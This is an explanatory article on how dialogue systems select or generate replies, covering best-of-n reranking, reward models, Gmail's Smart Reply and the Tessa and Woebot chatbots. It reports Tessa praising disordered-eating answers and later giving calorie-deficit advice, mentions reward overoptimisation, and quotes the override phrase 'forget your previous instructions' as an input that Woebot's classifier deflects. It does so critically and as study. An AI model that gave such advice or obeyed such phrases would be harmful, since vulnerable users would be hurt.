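# Choosing a Reply or Writing One: Response Selection and Free Generation in Aligned Dialogue Systems

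## How dialogue systems choose or write their replies

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or speech. It can either pick an existing reply or compose a new one word by word. Jurafsky and Martin (2021), in *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, call these methods response by retrieval and response by generation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which write new replies. Developers can still use selection with these models by having the model draft several replies and showing the user only one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training such models, notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

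Early systems fell between choosing a reply and writing one. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, matched the user's sentence against a pattern and rearranged it, so that "You hate me" came back as "What makes you think I hate you". When no keyword matched, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". A template like ELIZA's fixes most of the words in the reply and takes the rest from the user's sentence. According to a later draft of Jurafsky and Martin's chapter (2025), most commercial assistants used pre-written templates to ask their questions until quite recently.

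The difference matters to a developer who wants a system to say some things and never others. Staff can read stored replies before any user sees them, but they can't do this with generated replies, which don't exist until the user asks.

Suppose a pharmacy runs a chat service, and a customer writes: "I forgot my blood pressure tablet this morning. Should I take two tonight?" The pharmacy wants the reply to advise against a double dose and offer a call with a pharmacist. Four designs would handle the message differently.

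### Retrieval from a closed list

In the first design, the pharmacy's staff write a few hundred replies before launch. These form the candidate pool, the set of possible replies from which the system chooses at a given turn. Here the pool is also a closed list, meaning that it is complete before the conversation starts and the system can say nothing outside it. The selector decides which candidate to show, and may be a hand-written rule, a classifier or a scoring model.

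A common selector works by similarity. One neural network turns the customer's message $q$ into a list of numbers $h_q$, and a second turns each stored reply $r$ into a list $h_r$ of the same length. In the version that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and returns the reply from the collection $C$ with the highest total:

$$\text{response}(q, C) = \underset{r \in C}{\arg\max}\; h_q \cdot h_r$$

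A variant looks for the stored *message* most like the new one and returns whatever reply followed it.

If the selector chooses correctly, the customer gets the pharmacist's paragraph on missed blood pressure tablets, word for word. It might instead pick the paragraph on missed contraceptive pills, which is accurate and well written but doesn't answer the customer's question. Even if nobody wrote anything about missed doses, some reply still has the highest score, and the system will show it unless the developer has allowed for abstention. This means setting a minimum score below which the system declines to answer or gives a fixed fallback.

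Retrieval-based systems choose each reply from a fixed set and write no new text, but many draw that set from large collections of past human conversation that no editor has read through. COBOT, a chatbot from 2000 that Jurafsky and Martin describe, picked its sentences from a corpus that included the Unabomber's manifesto, articles on alien abduction and the script of *The Big Lebowski*.

### Free generation

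A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In an example from Stanford University lecture slides, a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. The system appends the token, computes new probabilities and draws again until the reply is finished.

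Developers can adjust how random the draw is. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Slides for the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture contrast the extremes with the prompt "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France", while unrestricted sampling can produce "accordion Tuesday gravel". A setting called temperature covers the range in between. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the four probabilities above become roughly 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02, so the most likely token is chosen more often.

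Free generation shows the user the first reply this process produces, without comparing it with any other and before any person has read it. The pharmacy's customer could get a better reply than any on the list, since the model can respond to details such as "this morning" and "tonight". But the reply could also tell the customer to take both tablets.

A retrieval-augmented generator looks up documents and then uses them to write its own reply. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe a question-answering system built at OpenAI in which a language model searched the web, saved extracts from the pages it visited, and then composed an answer with the question and extracts in its input. Such a system retrieves documents, not replies, so a pharmacy could restrict the search to approved leaflets and still have no control over how the model words, shortens or misreads them. *Crossing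 the Conversational Chasm* (2021), a survey of task-oriented systems, describes hybrids that do retrieve candidate replies, but they pass these to a generator that writes the final text, so the wording is still not controlled.

### Reranking and best-of-n

The third design, called reranking, keeps the generator and adds a selector after it. The system samples several replies to the customer's message from the generator, which is called the base model. It then scores the replies and shows the one with the highest score. The system creates a new candidate pool for each message and discards all the replies except the one it shows.

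Its most common form is best-of-n, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write out as an algorithm of three steps:

1. Draw $n$ replies independently from the base model.
2. Ask a reward model for the score of each reply.
3. Return the reply with the highest score.

Generating several drafts helps only if they differ. Greedy decoding would produce the same reply $n$ times, which is one reason developers sample at temperatures well above zero.

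The reward model in step 2 stands in for human judgement, which is too slow and costly to consult on every message. To train one, developers show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 such comparisons and trained their final reward models on around 16,000 of them. The reward model is usually itself a language model, altered so that it outputs a single number $r$ instead of text. Lambert gives the standard link between those numbers and people's choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

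$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If a draft that warns against doubling the dose scores 2 and a draft that permits it scores 0, the formula predicts that people will prefer the warning 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged. A score of 2 therefore does not by itself mean that a reply is good or safe, and best-of-n will still return a draft when all $n$ are bad. The scores are also only estimates. Huang and colleagues account for this by defining the true reward, which the developer never observes, separately from the imperfect reward model used to choose the reply.

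Many papers call best-of-n "rejection sampling", and Nakano and colleagues use the two names together. In statistics, the term refers to an older and different procedure, which an appendix to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes for contrast. That procedure starts with a target distribution and accepts each draw with a probability calculated to reproduce it. If the generator warns against the double dose in half its drafts and the target is 90%, the procedure would accept every draft that gives the warning and one in nine of those that do not. The accepted drafts then follow the 90:10 target, and a batch might yield several of them or none. Best-of-n has no target distribution and always returns one draft. Lambert reserves "rejection sampling" for a third method, in which developers pick the top-scoring drafts and then fine-tune the model on them. *Statistical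 Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) lists other papers with that usage. Checking whether the model's weights changed helps show which method a paper means.

### Direct optimisation

Best-of-n leaves the base model unchanged, so it keeps writing the same mix of good and bad drafts, and the system has to generate $n$ of them every time a customer writes. The fourth design, direct optimisation, moves that computation into training. It changes the generator's weights, the learned numbers that determine its token probabilities, to make high-scoring replies more likely. The trained model then answers the customer with a single draft.

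Reinforcement learning is the best-known way to do this. The model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. Repeated over many prompts, this can raise the average score a great deal. Nakano and colleagues used the same reward model for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n selection from 4, 16 or 64 drafts, and Anthropic's researchers made a similar comparison in their 2022 red-team work. Selection and training can be compared because both can serve the same goal.

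Because the reward model is imperfect, hard training against it carries a risk called overoptimisation: the score keeps rising while the true quality of the replies falls. The usual precaution is to charge the model for moving away from its starting point. In simplified form, training maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

where $Q$ is the starting model's distribution over replies, $P$ is the new model's, and the number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

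$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Pretend that only two replies to the pharmacy's customer are possible, one that warns against the double dose and one that permits it, and that the starting model gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the warning has 0.9 and the permission 0.1. The divergence is

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats.}$$

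The KL divergence would be zero if nothing had changed, and $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, if the new model always gave the warning. It would also be 0.368 if the new model had shifted the other way and gave permission 90% of the time, because KL divergence measures how much the replies have changed, not whether they have improved.

Best-of-n also shifts the distribution of replies, but without changing the model's weights. Lambert points out that one can measure its KL divergence from the base model just as for a trained model, so best-of-n and training can be compared on the same scale.

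### Where a developer can intervene

A developer who dislikes what the pharmacy's system says has three things to work on: the pool, the selector and the generator's weights.

Developers can change a closed list by writing, editing or deleting replies. They have less control over a sampled pool. They can rewrite the model's instructions, adjust the temperature or ask for more drafts, but the drafts still come from the base model. If half of its drafts contain the warning, a batch of four will include at least one such draft about 94% of the time. If only one draft in a hundred does, the figure is about 4%, and in the remaining batches even a perfect selector has no good reply to choose. Pools can also mix sources. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes ensemble systems in which retrieved and generated replies compete, and *Survey on Evaluation Methods for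 Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes selectors that choose among the outputs of several dialogue systems.

The selector is a separate part, so a developer can replace it without retraining the generator. The pharmacy might add a rule that rejects any draft containing "take two", or train a new reward model on comparisons made by pharmacists. The selector can also be the same kind of model as the generator. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes Google's email system of the same name, which scored the entries on an approved list using a network that could have written replies itself.

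Changing the weights has the broadest effect because it alters the probabilities behind every reply, including replies to messages that nobody thought to test. It leaves no list of rejected drafts to inspect. A developer can also combine it with selection. Nakano and colleagues, for example, drew some of their best-of-n drafts from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

Four questions help in comparing systems built on these designs. The first is which replies the system can give. A closed list can be read in full, but a generator's range is practically unlimited, and reranking makes bad replies rarer without necessarily ruling any of them out. The second is who or what checks a reply before the user reads it, which may be a pharmacist months before launch, a reward model a fraction of a second beforehand, or nobody. The third is how the system fails. A sound paragraph in the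 wrong place does a different kind of harm from a fluent falsehood, and a selector with a consistent flaw will keep choosing replies with the same kind of mistake. The fourth is how quickly someone can correct a fault. A pharmacist can delete a bad entry from a list in a minute. Adding a rule to the selector takes longer, because somebody has to check which good drafts it also blocks. Fixing a fault in the weights requires new training data, another training run and new tests, and it may also change replies that used to be fine.

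## Gmail's Smart Reply, a model confined to an approved list

Smart Reply offers up to three short replies beneath an incoming email, each ready to edit or send. Google launched it in November 2015 in Inbox, its alternative app for Gmail accounts, and by 2016 it assisted with 10% of the replies people sent from Inbox on their phones.

Google had trained the neural network on real emails, so its most probable reply was not always one that Google wanted to suggest. Kannan and colleagues give "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone" as examples. Banning certain words would have dealt with swearing and misspellings, but not with offensive remarks that could be made entirely of ordinary words. The engineers therefore used the network to score replies and limited its choices to a list of sentences prepared in advance.

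### From an email to three suggestions

Only about 11% of emails reached that network. The triggering model, a smaller network that took less computation to run, first estimated how likely the user was to answer each email from a phone. It used the words of the message and facts about the sender, such as whether the user had replied to that person before. It was meant to filter out newsletters, open-ended questions and sensitive topics. This is a form of abstention, but it depends only on the email and its sender. Kannan and colleagues describe no minimum score that a reply had to reach once an email had passed.

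The scoring network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a type of neural network that reads text one word at a time. After reading the email $o$, it could give the probability of any reply $r$ by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the email and on the words before it:

$$P(r \mid o) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(r_i \mid o, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

The highest-scoring replies often meant the same thing. For the email "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", all of the top ten accepted the invitation. A diversity component corrected this in two steps. It first went down the ranking and skipped any reply with the same intent as an earlier suggestion. Then, if one of the top two remaining replies was clearly positive and none of the top three was negative, it replaced the third with the best negative reply on the list. For the meeting email, the user saw "Sure, I'll be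 there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." When Google switched the component off in a test, the click-through rate fell by about 7.5%.

### How Google built the list

For privacy reasons, the engineers could not read users' emails. They could inspect only statistics on anonymised sentences that many different people had written, and they started with the few million most frequent. A sentence that thousands of people have typed is unlikely to identify any of them. This safeguard matters when comparing Smart Reply with Iruda, a Korean chatbot that answered with real people's messages.

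Software first reduced each sentence to its core, so that "Thanks for your kind update." and "Thanks for the status update." counted as variants of one message. The engineers then defined about 100 clusters, one per intent, and gave each three to five example sentences. Kannan and colleagues name "thanks", "sounds good" and "i love you" among the clusters.

An algorithm extended these labels to the remaining sentences by linking sentences that shared words or short phrases and passing labels along the links. An unlabelled sentence thus took on the intent of the labelled ones it most resembled. To find intents that nobody had thought of, the algorithm picked 100 sentences that still had no label, treated each as a possible new cluster, and ran again. It repeated these steps until no new clusters appeared.

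Human raters checked the result. They saw a sentence with its cluster's name and a few other members, and judged whether the sentence belonged there. They weren't asked whether Gmail should suggest it. A curt, dismissive reply would pass if it was in a cluster of similar replies, so the politeness of the list depended heavily on which clusters Google kept.

### How a trie keeps the network on the list

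Scoring every reply on a long list for every email would have taken too long. The engineers stored the list as a prefix tree, or trie, in which replies that begin with the same words share a branch. A list of just three replies, "Yes, I can", "Yes, I will" and "Sorry, I can't", looks like this:

```
start ─┬─ Yes ──── I ─┬─ can     (end)
       │              └─ will    (end)
       └─ Sorry ── I ─── can't   (end)
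```

Smart Reply explored the trie by beam search, which builds replies from left to right and, after each word, keeps only the most probable beginnings. The number it keeps is the beam size. Smart Reply also discarded every beginning that did not appear in the trie, whereas ordinary beam search can continue with any word in the network's vocabulary.

Take the meeting invitation again, with invented probabilities and a beam size of 2. The network's most probable first word is "Yup", at 0.35, followed by "Yes" at 0.30 and "Sorry" at 0.20. No branch starts with "Yup", so the search drops it and keeps the other two. The only word available after either is "I", to which the network gives 0.5 after "Yes" and 0.9 after "Sorry". The two beginnings now stand at 0.15 and 0.18. For the last word, the network gives "can" 0.5 and "will" 0.4 on the first branch, and "can't" 0.6 on the second. The finished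 replies score as follows:

| Reply | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, I can | 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Yes, I will | 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.060 |
| Sorry, I can't | 0.20 × 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.108 |

The search returns "Sorry, I can't". It could never have returned "Yes, I can't", even though all three words are in the trie, because no branch leads from "Yes, I" to "can't".

With a beam size of 1, the search would have kept only "Yes" after the first step and ended with "Yes, I can", missing the reply with the highest score. Kannan and colleagues measured how often the real system avoided such misses by comparing its search with scoring every reply on the list. The two methods chose the same best reply 93% of the time at a beam size of 16 and 99% at 128. The amount of computation the search needs depends on the beam size and the length of the replies, not on the length of the list.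 With a beam size of 16 and replies of up to ten words, the search takes about 160 steps whether the list holds a thousand replies or a million.

Those percentages concern the quality of the search. The guarantee about its output has no error rate. If $R$ is the list and $S(o)$ is the set of suggestions for an email $o$, then

$$S(o) \subseteq R \quad \text{for every possible email } o$$

where $S(o)$ may be empty. This holds for an email unlike anything in the training data, for one that somebody has written to manipulate the system, and even for a network whose weights are nonsense, since none of these can add a branch to the trie. The diversity rule doesn't weaken it either, because it only removes listed replies or swaps one for another. Anyone who wants to confirm the guarantee has to check the list and the search code, and can ignore the network.

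### What the guarantee leaves to the selector

The guarantee covers each sentence on its own, not whether it suits the email above it. "That's great news!" is a harmless sentence, but it would be a dreadful reply to a message about a death. Reviewers can't rule out such mismatches in advance because there is no limit to the possible emails. Smart Reply produced about 12,900 different suggestions a day in 2016, so checking each one against just 1,000 sample emails would have required about 12.9 million judgements. Google relied on the selector to match replies to emails.

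An early prototype tended to answer "I love you" to almost anything, according to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015). The network was trained to predict likely replies, and people write "I love you" so often that it was a safe guess whenever the email gave little indication of the right answer. Miklós (2015), in a launch announcement with the same title, recalled it as a common suggestion when Google's staff tried the feature at work. Removing "I love you" from the list would have stopped the prototype from suggesting it, but it is a good reply to some emails, and "Thanks" and "Sounds good" were also appearing too often for the same reason.

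The engineers corrected the score instead. They adjusted each reply's probability by a measure of how common the reply was in general. Neither Google Research nor Kannan and colleagues give the exact formula, but the simplest version divides one probability by the other:

$$\text{score}(r, o) = \frac{P(r \mid o)}{P(r)}$$

Suppose an email asks for the March sales figures. The network gives "I love you" a probability of 0.02 and "I'll send them today" 0.01, so "I love you" ranks higher. But if "I love you" makes up 0.02 of all replies and "I'll send them today" only 0.0005, dividing each probability by the reply's overall frequency gives scores of 1 and 20. A score of 1 means the email has made the reply no more likely than usual. Applied at full strength, this division would favour rare and peculiar sentences, and Kannan and colleagues describe their own correction as light. It still pushed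 a bare "Yes!" out of the top ten for the meeting invitation.

For Google's next selector, Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, replaced the LSTM with the two-network similarity selector common in retrieval-based systems. Google could run every listed reply through the reply network ahead of time, then process only the email when it arrived.

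In training, the new networks learned to pick out the true reply to an email from among replies to other emails. Common replies kept appearing among the wrong answers, so the networks learned to mark them down. Asked "Did you manage to print the document?", the system suggested "It's printed." and "I have printed it." where most people would want "Yes, I did." Henderson and colleagues added a bonus for replies that are common in general:

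$$S_f(x, y) = S_m(x, y) + \alpha \log P_{\text{LM}}(y)$$

Here $S_m$ is the score for email $x$ and reply $y$, $P_{\text{LM}}(y)$ is the reply's general probability according to a language model, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The engineers had to give common replies a bonus, after having to penalize them with the LSTM. The bonus raised the rate at which users clicked on suggestions from 67% to 88% of the old system's rate. Further changes to the training data and the networks raised it to 104%, with a response time of 1% of the original.

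The new version kept the fixed list, and the guarantee became easier to see. Without the trie, the LSTM could have written unlisted sentences, but the new networks produce only scores and can't write at all. *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017) announced the new version as Google extended the feature from Inbox to Gmail.

### Acceptable sentences in the wrong place

In *I Can't Reply with That*, Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) studied how such mismatches look to users. They first interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company about awkward suggestions. From the interviews and other sources, they built 132 pairs of an email and an unsuitable reply, in seven categories such as impolite, confusing and emotionally dissonant. About 84% of the replies came from suggestions that a large email provider was using in April 2019, though the researchers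 had changed a word or so in roughly a third of those.

They then showed the pairs to 259 paid judges, varying whether the email had a greeting and closing and whether it came from a coworker, supervisor, mentor, friend, sibling or parent. Six judges rated each version, which produced 9,504 ratings. The judges found dissonant replies the least appropriate, worse than impolite ones. In one dissonant pair, the writer reports that a doctor has found them in good health, and the reply is "That's too bad." The judges rewrote the reply to improve it in 70% of cases, and they were about seven times as likely to add words as to remove them.

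Because the researchers had chosen the pairs to be bad, the ratings don't show how often real users meet such suggestions. They do help separate faults that a developer can fix by editing the list from faults that only a better selector can fix. "Let me know what he says", as a reply to somebody on their way to the doctor, assumes the doctor is a man. An editor can fix that by changing "he" to "they" once. "That's too bad" needs a better selector, because it is the right reply to other emails. Judges would have sent 35.6% of the replies unchanged to a supervisor and 39.6% to a parent, a smaller difference than one might expect.

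Robertson and colleagues also examined 8.3 million suggestions from Microsoft's Outlook, which, much like Gmail, drew on a curated set of frequent replies. The suggestions shown to users were shorter and more positive than the set as a whole, and the ones users clicked were slightly shorter and more positive still. Balancing the list therefore doesn't ensure balanced suggestions, because the selector determines how often each reply appears.

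Shay, Davidson and Grinberg (2024), in *EnronSR*, found a similar tilt in Gmail. They used emails from Enron, an American energy company, that became public after it collapsed. In May 2022 they set up Gmail accounts for 150 of its former employees, re-sent a sample of the messages in their original order, and recorded what Smart Reply suggested. This gave them 3,406 emails with both Smart Reply's suggestions and the reply a person had sent.

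About 81% of the suggestions were positive in tone, and human replies were negative twice as often as the suggestions. One employee replied to an email with "I do not want my name in the article", while Smart Reply's three suggestions for that email were "Will do.", "Thanks, I'll take a look." and "Looks good to me." All three would pass any review of the approved list, but sending any of them would have conveyed the opposite of what the employee meant.

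The researchers also had GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, write a reply to each email that a person had answered:

| | Human replies | Smart Reply | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words (first sentence for human and GPT-3 replies) | 9.79 | 3.18 | 9.54 |
| Average similarity in meaning to the human reply | – | 0.252 | 0.309 |

Similarity here is a score computed from numerical representations of the two texts, where 1 means identical meaning. GPT-3's replies were closer to the human ones, even though it had one attempt per email and Smart Reply was scored only on the best of its three suggestions. GPT-3's tone was also closer to that of the human replies. Both similarity scores are low, partly because the employees knew things about their work that weren't in any email. A reply can also be suitable without resembling the one a person sent.

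Shay and colleagues point out that GPT-3 provides no bounds on what it may write, whereas Smart Reply chooses from a finite set. They took the point about Smart Reply from the 2016 paper and did not count unsafe replies from either system. Their comparison therefore roughly estimates how much the closed list reduces relevance, but it doesn't measure how much harm the list prevents.

### Gmail's suggestions since 2024

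Google has since moved towards replies written by a model. Google's *Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies* (2024) announced longer suggestions, which its Gemini language models base on the whole email thread. After Google's 2025 developer conference, PhoneArena's *Gmail Smart Replies are changing again* reported that the suggestions would also draw on the user's past emails and files. According to Fortune (2026), by January 2026 the feature was called Suggested Replies and could better match the user's tone and style.

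Google tells users in its help pages that Gmail "drafts a personalized response" with details from their emails, such as flight times or hotel booking codes. A closed list of replies written in advance couldn't contain these details.

Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail* lists Suggested Replies in English only, worldwide for subscribers to its paid plans but only in the United States for people with free personal accounts. Other users may still receive suggestions from the older fixed list, though the page does not state whether they do. Gmail and several rival apps also go a step further from selection by letting the user type an instruction and receive a complete draft, as *Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) describes.

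Users have served as a check since 2015 by reading a suggestion before sending it. They know who the sender is and what they want to say, so they can catch mismatches that no review of the list could rule out. The selector's mistakes also did little harm, because users could ignore a bad suggestion. A chatbot that sends its chosen reply straight to the person it is talking to has no such check, even if clinicians wrote the replies, as they did for the health chatbots Woebot and Tessa. Gmail users now have more to check, and a wrong flight time in a fluent paragraph is easier to miss than an unsuitable "Sounds good."

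## Tessa and Woebot, clinician-written replies compared with generated ones

Tessa and Woebot were mental-health chatbots that sent replies to users without human review. Both began with replies that people had written in advance. In 2022, Tessa's operator added a language model to a version already in public use, and the chatbot later gave weight-loss advice to a woman with a history of eating disorders. Woebot's developer tested a language model behind several layers of checks in a randomised trial in 2023, and appears never to have released it to the public.

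### Tessa's script

Tessa delivered Body Positive, a course for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder. The course grew out of an online programme that worked better when a human moderator encouraged the participants. Moderators were too expensive to provide for large numbers of people, so the researchers tried to automate some of the encouragement. They wrote an introduction and eight conversations on topics such as exercise, healthy eating and critical comments. X2AI, a chatbot company later known as Cass, ran the conversations on its platform.

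Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, describe how this version performed between September 2019 and May 2020, when 2,409 users sent it 52,129 comments. Seven team members divided up the transcripts and looked for faulty or unsuitable replies.

One prompt asked users to name a few things that made them feel good about themselves, such as their humour, family or achievements. A user wrote, "I hate my appearance, my personality sucks, my family does not like me", and added that they had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" and moved on to the next topic.

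The sentence would have suited a user who had just listed some good qualities, which is what the researchers expected people to do. They had written one follow-up line for the prompt, and Tessa sent it whatever the user typed. If $s$ is the current position in the script and $u$ is the user's message, the reply at a prompt like this was

$$r = f(s)$$

with no $u$ on the right-hand side. Tessa's script gave the same guarantee as Smart Reply's list, but Smart Reply's network at least read the email before choosing.

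Other prompts went wrong in the same way. One user, asked when they had felt best about their body, answered, "When I was underweight and could see my bones." The scripted follow-up began, "It is awesome that you can recognize a moment when you felt confident". Another user, asked to set a small goal for healthy eating, wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa responded with a suggestion to "pat yourself on the back for doing this hard work". These replies did more damage than irrelevant ones would have, because they rewarded the thinking that the course was meant to change. The praise is harmful only after certain answers, so a reviewer who reads only the script would not see the problem.

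### Repairing the script

The researchers replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. The reply to "Don't eat" became "Thanks for taking the time to think about this", which no longer praises the answer but, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't address it either.

For some prompts they also wrote alternative replies and used a classifier from X2AI to choose among them. It sorted each message by tone $v(u)$ into positive, negative or unsure, so that the reply became

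$$r = f(s, v(u))$$

A user who criticized themselves when asked about their good qualities could now receive "Sometimes it is difficult to remember the good qualities that you possess", followed by a suggestion to think of what someone who knew them well would say.

The classifier also made mistakes. When Tessa asked users to post an unretouched photo of themselves, it classified "No, sorry" as agreement, and Tessa answered "Great!" Even a classifier that identified tone perfectly would miss some dangerous answers, such as the one from the user who felt best when their bones showed, because that user was describing a happy memory.

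Keyword rules caused a different problem. One user resolved to avoid negative talk about her body because "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations". The words "hurting myself" set off X2AI's crisis module, and Tessa asked whether she had thought about taking her life. She said no, but the conversation kept repeating itself until she wrote "I broke the bot" and left. The researchers switched off the triggers unrelated to the course. They kept the crisis module despite the risk of more false alarms, because it might catch a real emergency. It went off nine times during the study.

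This took fairly little work. The team spent at most 60 hours reading transcripts over six months, plus eight one-hour meetings, and could edit most replies without help from X2AI's engineers. Some edits created new faults. After the team added a reminder message, for example, some users who tried to unsubscribe kept receiving messages.

From 10 March 2020, with many of the changes in place, the team reviewed another 26,305 lines of user comments and found only several minor errors, none of which harmed the user's experience. That is about half of all the comments in the study, so it is good evidence that the repairs removed most of the faults the reviewers were looking for, but weaker evidence about what users thought. The reviewers included people who had written the script, and they had no fixed definition of an error and did not measure how often they agreed. They may well have counted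 a neutral reply to "Don't eat" as acceptable.

### A generator under the same name

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a non-profit that had helped to fund Tessa, later offered the chatbot to the public. In 2022 Cass added a question-and-answer feature built on a generative model, as part of what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade". Tessa could now send replies that nobody had written in advance.

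In spring 2023, NEDA announced that it would close its telephone helpline, which had served nearly 70,000 people the year before, and promoted Tessa as a resource. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot that May. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. A diet programme might give anyone the same advice, but focusing on weight loss can worsen an eating disorder.

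According to Maxwell's account in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023), NEDA at first called her claims a lie on social media, then deleted the post when she sent screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, reproduced the problem. NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than a day after receiving the screenshots.

The two organisations disagree about whether NEDA authorised the change. Rauws says that NEDA's contract covered it. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, says that Cass never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA "did not and would not have approved" it. The contract might show who is right, but Michigan Public does not quote it. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, said that by design it "couldn't go off the rails", which was true of the version the team had built and tested. Morris's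 report on the withdrawal, citing Fitzsimmons-Craft, still described Tessa as having a limited number of programmed responses.

A second dispute concerns an earlier complaint. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorders charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa recommended fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Rauws says this came from the script and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that the team wrote it. Searching a dated copy of the script for the sentence would settle the question. Automatically checking every reply Tessa sent against the script would have revealed the upgrade as soon as the first unlisted sentence appeared. A closed list protects users only while the software still draws on it, and somebody other than the operator needs a way to check that it does.

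Cass quickly removed the snack reply, and deleting a sentence from a script removes it for every user. Correcting one generated answer may not prevent another bad one. Rauws says that early in 2023 a generated answer fell outside NEDA's guidelines and that this "was addressed right away", though Thompson says she doesn't know which incident he means. Maxwell received her diet advice afterwards.

There are no comparable counts for the generative Tessa, so this evidence doesn't show that it gave bad replies more often than the scripted one. Ostroff thinks the distinction matters little to the person harmed, and the scripted praise for "Don't eat" supports her. But the versions differed in how bad their replies could be, since the scripted Tessa could not have set anyone a calorie target unless an author had put one in the script.

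Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, argue that even the original Tessa was not truly rule-based, because it used an AI classifier, and they cite the "great qualities" reply as evidence. The example doesn't support them well, because that reply was a standard scripted line and the classifier was part of the repair. A classifier that only picks among written replies also cannot produce new ones. Sharp and colleagues warn more convincingly that researchers cannot assume results for one version of a chatbot will hold after an upgrade.

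### Woebot's trial

Woebot led its users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared a generative version with a rules-based one. In October 2023 an outside research contractor recruited 160 adults across the United States and randomly assigned 81 to the generative version and 79 to the rules-based one. Participants used their assigned version for two weeks. The trial excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or who reported suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent.

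Both versions had the same few features. Woebot asked how the user was feeling and what was wrong, restated the problem, and asked whether it had understood. It then offered an exercise in challenging negative thoughts, or a gratitude journal if the user was in a good mood.

The generative version wrote most of its text with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022 that is now several generations old. No user dealt with the model directly. Each message and reply went through a series of checks:

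1. A classifier looked for signs that the user intended to harm themselves or somebody else. If it found any, the message never reached the language model, and Woebot offered a list of helplines.
2. Another classifier judged whether the message was on topic. Gibberish, unrelated questions and commands such as "forget your previous instructions" led back to the exercise.
3. The language model received the message together with written rules. It was not to diagnose, give medical advice, use offensive language or answer off-topic questions.
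4. A content filter from Microsoft, which hosted the model, screened both the prompt and the reply for hate, sexual violence and self-harm.
5. Woebot's software confirmed that the reply had the right format and contained no banned words.

The last two steps resemble the abstention rules covered formally in a later section. They could accept or reject a reply but did not compare it with others, so they were not reranking.

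The two groups' results were as follows:

| | Generative version | Rules-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Problems accurately reflected | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Satisfaction (scale of 8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |

The first row shows the only large difference. The rules-based version misunderstood 31% of the problems users described, and the generative version misunderstood 2%. Users decided whether Woebot had understood them, and two members of the study team counted their answers. Some users may have said yes out of politeness, but that would have made both versions look more accurate.

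In one conversation, a user reported a stressful day and then wrote "I'm depressed". The model replied that the stress seemed to have left the user feeling down and asked whether that was right, and the user answered, "Pretty much." A generator can build such a reply from whatever the user has mentioned. A rules-based system has to match the message to a problem that somebody anticipated, and Tessa's script failed when users wrote something unexpected. Unlike Tessa's praise, Woebot's regular question "Is that right?" at least gave users a chance to correct the bot.

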